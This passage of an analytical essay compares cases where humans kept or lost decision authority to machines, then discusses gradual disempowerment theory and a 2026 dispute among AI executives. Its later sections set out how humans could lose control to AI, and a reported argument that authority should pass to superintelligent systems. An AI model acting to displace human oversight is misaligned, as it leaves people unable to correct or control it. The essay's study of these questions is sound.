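| Tennis line calls | No | No | No | No? | No | No | No | No |
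| *Human stayed: cases with the feature* | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| *Machine took over: cases with the feature* | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The doubtful entries have these reasons:

- Workers: Doctors' associations can delay a machine, but Utah started its prescription trial without consulting its medical licensing board. Federal judges are a powerful profession, yet they fought the binding guidelines for years and lost in the Supreme Court. Lift operators could paralyse New York's offices but couldn't stop a landlord from ordering automatic lifts.
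- Liability: No doctor approves a defibrillator's shock, but a patient could try to sue the doctor who chose the settings.
- Objection in principle: The international pilots' federation doubts that single-pilot flying could ever be safe enough, which is a claim about safety that hardly any evidence could answer. Critics of automated prescribing mostly argue about safety too, though some patients may want a human regardless. Wimbledon's traditionalists objected to losing the line judges more than to a machine calling a ball out.
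- Stakes: A fire in a metro tunnel could kill far more people than Washington's crash did. A doctor or a defibrillator can make a deadly mistake, but normally with one patient at a time.
- Conversion cost: Paris paid a lot for Line 4 but got extra trains on a crowded line. Single-pilot flying would need redesigned cockpits, at an unknown price. Medical software is cheap, but a clinic may have to buy cameras and train staff. Automatic control added little to the price of a new lift, while replacing an old one presumably cost more.
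- Law: American rules once required a flight engineer on heavy airliners, but the regulator had dropped them by the time of the 1981 dispute. A judge has to pass sentence, but Congress can dictate much of its length. Congress put the American policy on nuclear launch into law only in the 2025 defence act.
- Measure: Everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, but nobody has a crash record for single-pilot airliners. A missile warning is either real or false, but there is no agreed right answer on whether to fire back. Doctors can often check a diagnosis later, while the best treatment depends partly on what the patient wants.

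### One feature at a time

None of the features is necessary, because none appears in all five cases where the human stayed. Organised workers aren't sufficient either, since Paris converted Line 4 despite its strong unions. London's unions can stop trains, but nobody has tested whether they could stop a conversion. The RMT's vote for more strikes in September 2026 was over the kind of four-day week on offer, according to *London cannot afford an 'Autumn of Discontent' of Tube strikes* (Challoner, 2026).

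Of the features compared, liability is the worst at explaining where humans kept their authority. Judges kept theirs even though they are immune from lawsuits, and the maker of the diabetic eye test took on the liability and removed the need for a physician's signature.

Automation replaced the flight engineer even though the stakes were catastrophic. Lowering the threshold from a hundred deaths to one would make the column fit even less well, because defibrillators and lifts would also count, and four of the five cases in each half of the table would then have the feature.

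London and Paris have the same entries in all seven columns but different outcomes. Rubinson and Ragin call this a contradiction, and treat it as a sign that the researcher may have misclassified a case or left out a condition. Public attitudes are unlikely to be the missing condition, since YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with staff on board. A better candidate is cost compared with use:

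Paris Line 4: €480 million ÷ 700,000 daily passengers = about €690 per daily passenger

whole Tube: £7 billion ÷ 4 million daily passengers = £1,750 per daily passenger

London's cost per passenger is roughly three times as high as Paris's, and the real gap is probably wider because the £7 billion figure appears to exclude new signals. If the column measured cost per passenger, Paris would become a "No" and the contradiction would disappear. That change is reasonable, but adjusting definitions after seeing the outcomes can make almost any table fit.

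A legal requirement for a human best separates the cases where the human stayed from the others. It appears in four of the five cases where the human stayed (all except London) and in none of the others. That is 80%, and Rubinson and Ragin would want more than 90% before calling it almost always necessary. The requirement also explains less than it seems to, because such a law is often the result of winning the dispute. Governments can repeal it, as American regulators did with the requirement for a flight engineer, so the people with the power to change the law must have had some reason to keep it.

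### Veto holders and evidence

Tsebelis (1995) argues in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that rules become harder to change as the number of "veto players", the people or groups who must agree to a change, increases. Change also becomes harder as veto players' views move further apart and as the members of each group become more united.

Suppose a state must decide what share of prescription renewals software may issue without a doctor, and the share is now zero. Each body has a favourite share and will accept any share that is closer to its favourite than zero is. It will therefore accept anything up to twice its favourite:

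- The innovation office wants 40%, so it accepts up to 80%.
- The legislature wants 30%, so it accepts up to 60%.
- The medical board wants 5%, so it accepts up to 10%.

If all three must agree, software handles at most 10% of renewals. If the board has no veto, the limit rises to 60%. If the board has a veto and wants zero, nothing changes. Giving a veto to a fourth body that wants 50% would make no difference, because the most reluctant veto holder sets the limit.

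It therefore matters who has a veto. Tsebelis does not count a body that can only delay a decision, such as Britain's upper house, as a veto player, but accepts that courts and powerful interest groups can be. By this standard, Utah's licensing board had no veto, because the trial continued after the board asked the state to stop it. New York's transit union has one, because its contract terms stay in force after the contract expires. The Paris unions could stop most trains but had no veto over the conversion.

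A veto protects whatever arrangement already exists, which may favour the formula over the human. After Congress made the sentencing guidelines binding, judges needed someone else's consent to change them, and they waited 18 years for a change.

Someone also held a veto in several cases where the machine took over. American regulators could have refused the implanted defibrillator or the two-person cockpit, but they approved both after seeing the evidence. The FDA panel that at first refused to let AutoPap clear cervical smears on its own also changed its mind after seeing new evidence.

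Human authority seems most secure where a veto holder must consent to the change and there is no agreed measure of success. Sentencing and nuclear launch meet both conditions, and humans kept their role in both. No case where the machine took over meets both. When there is an agreed measure, evidence can change a veto holder's mind. Accident records, for example, persuaded the pilots' union to accept the loss of the flight engineer. A study of sentencing can't settle the matter in the same way, because judges may be pursuing something other than what risk scores measure.

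Two cases are weak evidence, and they can't show that the veto holder matters, because every case in the table without an agreed measure also has a veto holder. A better test would be a decision with neither. Hiring comes close, because people disagree about what makes the best applicant, but an employer can often buy screening software without anyone else's consent. Many employers have bought it, which fits the idea that veto holders matter, although many of them probably still leave the final choice to a person.

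The combination also leaves three of the five cases unexplained. In a looser version, a veto holder must consent but has no convincing evidence that the machine is good enough, either because people disagree on the measure or because there is no track record. This would cover the second pilot and much of medicine, leaving only London, where lack of money is a sufficient explanation. But the looser version comes close to saying that people refuse when they are unconvinced, which is nearly true by definition. Its substantive claim is that better evidence changes veto holders' minds.

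### The limits of small comparisons

The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic methods for comparing cases like these. The method of agreement looks for the one thing that all cases with the same outcome share. The method of difference compares two cases that are alike in everything except the suspected cause. But Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that neither method works for social questions. Two countries that were alike in everything else would also have the same trade policy, because a difference in policy must have a cause. By the same reasoning, London and Paris must differ in some way that the table doesn't show.

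Mill objected to the method of agreement because social outcomes have many causes. If humans stay in one field without a union, that shows only that a union isn't always necessary. A union may still be the main reason humans stay in another field, as it is for New York's conductors.

Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis to deal with combinations of causes and different routes to the same outcome. The method begins with a truth table, which lists every possible combination of the features. Seven features give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The ten cases here fill only nine of them, because London and Paris share one, so 119 have no example.

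The next step is to find two combinations that have the same outcome and differ in only one feature, and to drop that feature as irrelevant in that setting. Sentencing and nuclear launch differ only in catastrophic stakes, so the researcher drops the stakes. This can easily mislead, because the stakes are probably the main reason that presidents kept their authority, even though judges kept theirs without them. Rubinson and Ragin stress that the method describes patterns and can't establish causes, so the researcher has to go back to the individual cases.

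Lieberson argues in *Small N's and big conclusions* that applying Mill's methods to a few cases requires assuming that causes always produce their effects, that everything has been measured correctly, that there is only one cause, and that causes don't interact. Ragin's method avoids the last two assumptions, but it still requires correct measurement, which is hard to assume when 21 of the 70 entries are question marks.

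Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* recommends comparing probabilities instead of looking for causes that always work. The human stayed in three of the six cases where workers could block change and in two of the four where they couldn't, which is 50% either way. Changing the doubtful entry for lifts to "No" makes the figures 60% where workers could block change and 40% where they couldn't. Changing the entry for physicians instead reverses the two figures. Ten cases are too few to show whether unions make a difference on average.

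The choice of cases is a further problem. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim that suppressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based this claim on fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments tightly controlled workers. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, these differences accounted for 7%, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

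Workers could block change in three of the five cases where the human stayed, and in three of the other five. Someone who studied only the first group could make the same mistake about unions, concluding that they helped keep the human in place.

Geddes considers a few contrasting cases better than none, but weaker evidence than a larger random sample. These ten cases aren't a random sample of all the decisions that machines could make, so the even split between humans and machines doesn't show how often humans keep authority.

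Geddes also warns that the year in which a study ends can determine its conclusion. One economist ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when inflation seemed to be under control, but it soon rose again. Similarly, a 2024 version of the table would have listed Wimbledon's line judges among the humans who stayed.

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), replying to critics such as Geddes in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, argue that choosing cases by their outcome causes the usual bias when researchers generalise to a larger population, but is legitimate when the aim is to explain a particular set of cases completely. On that view, it is fair to ask why judges and presidents in particular kept their authority, but riskier to apply the answer to a new field. Mahoney and Terrie also regard a missing cause as a serious fault in this kind of research, and the contradiction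 between London and Paris is a warning that a cause may be missing here.

### Were the machines simply not good enough?

A simpler explanation is that humans stayed because machines couldn't do the whole job. How well this holds depends on the case:

- Second pilot: It holds best here. No system has been shown to take over reliably from a lone airline pilot who collapses, or to notice that a healthy one is making a poor decision.
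- Nuclear launch: It held during the false alarms of 1979 to 1983. Warning systems may be far better now, but nobody can demonstrate that they are good enough.
- Physician sign-off: It holds where somebody has to examine the patient, as with the programs of the 1970s, but fails for the diabetic eye test.
- London metro: It fails for driving, which the Victoria line automated in 1968. It has some force for evacuating narrow tunnels, but that is a reason to keep an attendant on the train, not a driver.
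- Sentencing: It is doubtful for predicting who will reoffend, where formulas have long competed with judges. For the whole sentence, nobody can say whether a machine is good enough until people agree on what a good sentence is.

The explanation also reveals little about when machines replace people. Lift operators and Wimbledon's line judges both kept their jobs for many years after machines could do the work.

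### How resistance starts and why it lasts

Humans may keep their authority for decades for reasons other than those that first led people to resist a machine. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes how an early choice that could have gone either way becomes hard to reverse as people invest money in it, build up knowledge that suits it, and acquire jobs and power that depend on it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, calls this process "increasing returns" and argues that it is common in politics.

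Fatal crashes led to the rule requiring a flight engineer, but union disputes kept a third person in some cockpits long after regulators had dropped the rule.

Doctors kept their authority partly because early medical programs saved them too little work, but that reason has mostly gone now that software can read a scan or a patient's record directly. Licensing, payment and FDA rules still favour keeping a professional involved, and changing any one of them would leave the others in place.

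London gave up its plans for driverless trains when money ran short. Those plans became harder to revive when it bought new Piccadilly line trains with cabs, and the next good opportunity to convert that line may be decades away. TfL is also struggling to maintain what it already has. *The tube is slowly falling apart* (Kersley, 2026) puts the funding gap at £6.5 billion, and *Deteriorating TfL network leading to increased delays for passengers* (London Assembly, 2026) calls for a strategy to stop the renewals backlog from growing.

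Fear of an irreversible mistake is enough to explain why humans still control nuclear launch, because that fear is as reasonable now as it was in 1960. The fear of automatic lifts faded as passengers got used to riding without an operator. Few operators outside the subway had a contract or a law that could protect their jobs after that, and most of those jobs were gone within about twenty years.

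## Will these arrangements last as AI improves?

Judges, presidents, and most doctors and pilots have kept their authority through decades of improvement in machines. According to a theory called gradual disempowerment, AI could change that by ending institutions' need for people, which is part of why institutions have served them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people influence governments and markets in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because states and companies can't run without human labour and judgement. A state that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a ruler who relies on soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. The argument then runs roughly like this:

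1. AI becomes able to do more of the work, better or more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.
3. Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI, for example, can lobby for rules that let them replace more people.
5. People eventually lose the ability to reverse the process, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

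States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need little tax from their citizens and can afford to ignore them more.

The contested fields give this theory mixed support. The Paris strike of December 2019 fits it well, because drivers could not stop the lines that ran without them. American judges fit it poorly, since they regained much of the freedom that the sentencing guidelines had taken away.

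In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the theory leaves out resistance. It treats people as onlookers, he argues, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised revolt, from the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 for rules on AI. He adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The case of New York's conductors supports his point, but the Luddites and the lift operators lost. Resistance has often delayed automation without preventing it.

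Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, power will end up with a few people rather than with none, because the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misbehaving AI. It also argues that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

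Defenders of the theory reply that formal power can become ceremonial. The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament but has not refused one since 1708. But English kings gave up their power only after a civil war and a revolution, so this is hardly an example of power fading without conflict. And even if the critic is right about leaders, the argument doesn't cover most people in the contested fields, such as drivers, doctors and trial judges. They might lose their authority even if a president kept real power.

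### What could push humans out

Better machines can turn a useful human check into a harmful one. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct answers. Here is what happens to 1,000 decisions as the machine improves:

| Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
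| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. With the weakest machine she removes 42% of the errors, and with the best one she more than doubles them. In practice she might do even worse, because the errors a better machine still makes are probably the hardest to spot.

The pressure to automate as AI improves depends on an agreed measure of the right answer, so it is strong for reading scans and weak for sentencing. More capable AI widens the performance gap between AI and people, but it doesn't settle how severely a court should punish a burglar.

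Human review also makes up a larger share of the cost as the machine gets cheaper. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review of a prescription renewal costs $12.50, about three times Doctronic's $4 fee. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. The paper asserts this without measuring it, but the reported speed of Cigna's denials suggests that some companies already think this way. The pressure to remove the human grows with the number of decisions, so it is much stronger for insurance claims than for nuclear launch. It is also weaker on an old metro line, where the main expense is the conversion.

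Competition is central to the theory, but most of the contested fields are shielded from it. London doesn't lose passengers to Paris by keeping its train drivers, and a defendant can't take his case to a faster court. Airlines do compete, but regulators hold them all to the same two-pilot rule. These fields are therefore poor evidence about ordinary businesses, which aren't shielded in this way. As AI becomes more capable, holding back puts a business at a greater disadvantage wherever its rivals are free to delegate decisions to AI.

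Military competition may be the hardest pressure to resist. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.

People can also lose the skill they need to check the machine. When Washington's Metro switched off automatic driving in 2009, its operators could still drive the trains by hand. A line that had run without drivers for twenty years would have no one able to do that. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop training for a job once they expect machines to take it, which may be well before machines can do it.

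Regulators can slow this loss by requiring practice, as they do with simulator training for pilots. But more capable AI gives people fewer reasons to practise and produces work that is harder to follow. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science within 20 years.

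### What could keep humans in

A veto holder can refuse a change however good the machine is. How long the veto lasts depends on its source. A union whose power comes from stopping work loses that power as machines become able to operate without its members. New York's transit union is safer because its veto rests on state law. A veto holder can also come to accept a change if better AI builds up a good record, though this is less likely where people disagree about what counts as a good record.

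Legal requirements are similar, since they remain in force until legislators repeal them, however capable AI becomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to favour AI partly because the law imposes payroll taxes and safety standards on human labour and leaves AI almost unregulated. In medicine and aviation, the law mostly favours humans by requiring a licensed doctor or a second pilot. Utah has shown that a state can waive such a rule quickly. Jedlička expects countries to diverge because their institutions differ, so Europe could still require a doctor's signature long after some American states had dropped the requirement.

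Rivals can also agree to hold back together. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers this fairly easy, because only a few governments and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another again and again. Whether it works depends on how soon cheating comes to light. Suppose that two rivals each gain 3 points a year while both keep a human in charge, and 1 point a year if neither does. A rival that secretly delegates gains 5 a year until the other finds out and does the same. Over ten years, each choice brings:

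keeping the agreement: 10 × 3 = 30

cheating, discovered after one year: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14

cheating, discovered after eight years: (8 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 42

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system ran for about eight years before the outside world heard much about it. Nuclear powers have a further reason for restraint, because a country that automated its launch decision would be in danger from its own false alarms. AI companies may see less danger to themselves in delegating decisions. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the companies' leaders increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint.

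It is unclear whether better AI would make such agreements easier. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might start a new one to make the first binding threat. The co-author is unsure which is more likely.

Low cost may be the most lasting reason to keep a human in charge of rare decisions. A country already has a president, so leaving the nuclear launch decision with him adds no salary. The main drawback is delay, but a country whose submarines can survive an attack has time to decide. More capable AI doesn't change any of this, although it could influence which options the president sees.

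### Machines that can argue

Most of the machines in the older cases did one narrow job. AutoPap could clear a cervical smear, but it couldn't draft the case for its own FDA approval. Current models can draft the reasons for a decision and advise the people who decide whether to trust those models.

Better AI weakens some existing safeguards. Wisconsin requires a judge who uses a risk score to give independent reasons for the sentence, but a language model could write plausible reasons in seconds. A medical board might ask AI to summarise the evidence on whether AI should prescribe. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to word them and what the law already is. A veto holder who relied on AI in this way would still have the right to refuse, but the AI's advice would have shaped its view of when to refuse.

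Officials can take advice without losing control, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as a problem only when it has effects such as distorting people's picture of reality or leaving them with value judgements that aren't really their own. Officials have always had advisers, and a board could ask another company's model to argue against the first one's case, although the two models might share blind spots.

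Some scholars think the past remains a good guide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as another stage in an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago. They compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganised how people deal with one another. The comparison is a useful reminder that institutions absorb technology slowly and in ways nobody planned. Their account of what the technology can do is less convincing, because saying that models "loosely approximate human reasoning" understates the abilities of systems that have since made major breakthroughs in mathematics.

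Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, offers some evidence that change will be slow. He told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that if people who expect AI to sideline humans had heard five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. The contested fields show the same lag between what machines can do and what people let them do. But The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball admitted he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people.

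AI could also shorten the lag by doing some of the conversion work. It might help redesign a cockpit for one pilot or prepare the safety case for a driverless line, but it can do much less about London's narrow tunnels.

### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much authority people should give up. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that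 makes the decisions worse.

Executives at rival companies had been speaking against a handover of society to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Ball calls the belief that AI will inevitably take over the running of society the "silent consensus" of his industry, and says he despises it. He published a version of his lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as a personal view rather than OpenAI's.

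Amodei replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern but in many cases favours letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because that would save lives. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) also reports that Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

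Both sides have a point. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks are compatible with his distinction between governing and finishing a task. In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think deserves reward. That passage is the hardest to reconcile with the distinction, but he presented the idea as only one possibility. His rivals are also building systems to automate more and more work, and Castro suggests that the companies may be closer in practice than they sound.

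The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) rejects a premise both sides share, arguing in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that building machines to replace people is undemocratic because nobody voted for it. Polls lend this some support. Castro cites a November survey from the University of Southern California as a sign that Americans broadly want more oversight of AI. But that preference does not predict what will happen. Most Americans also disapproved of automated parole scores, which remained in use.

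Amodei's distinction is hard to apply in some of the contested fields. Driving a train is clearly a task and starting a nuclear war an act of government. Sentencing one defendant also looks like a task, but software that sentenced every defendant would set the country's policy on punishment. The federal sentencing grid nearly did that for 18 years, though Congress had at least voted to create the commission that wrote it.
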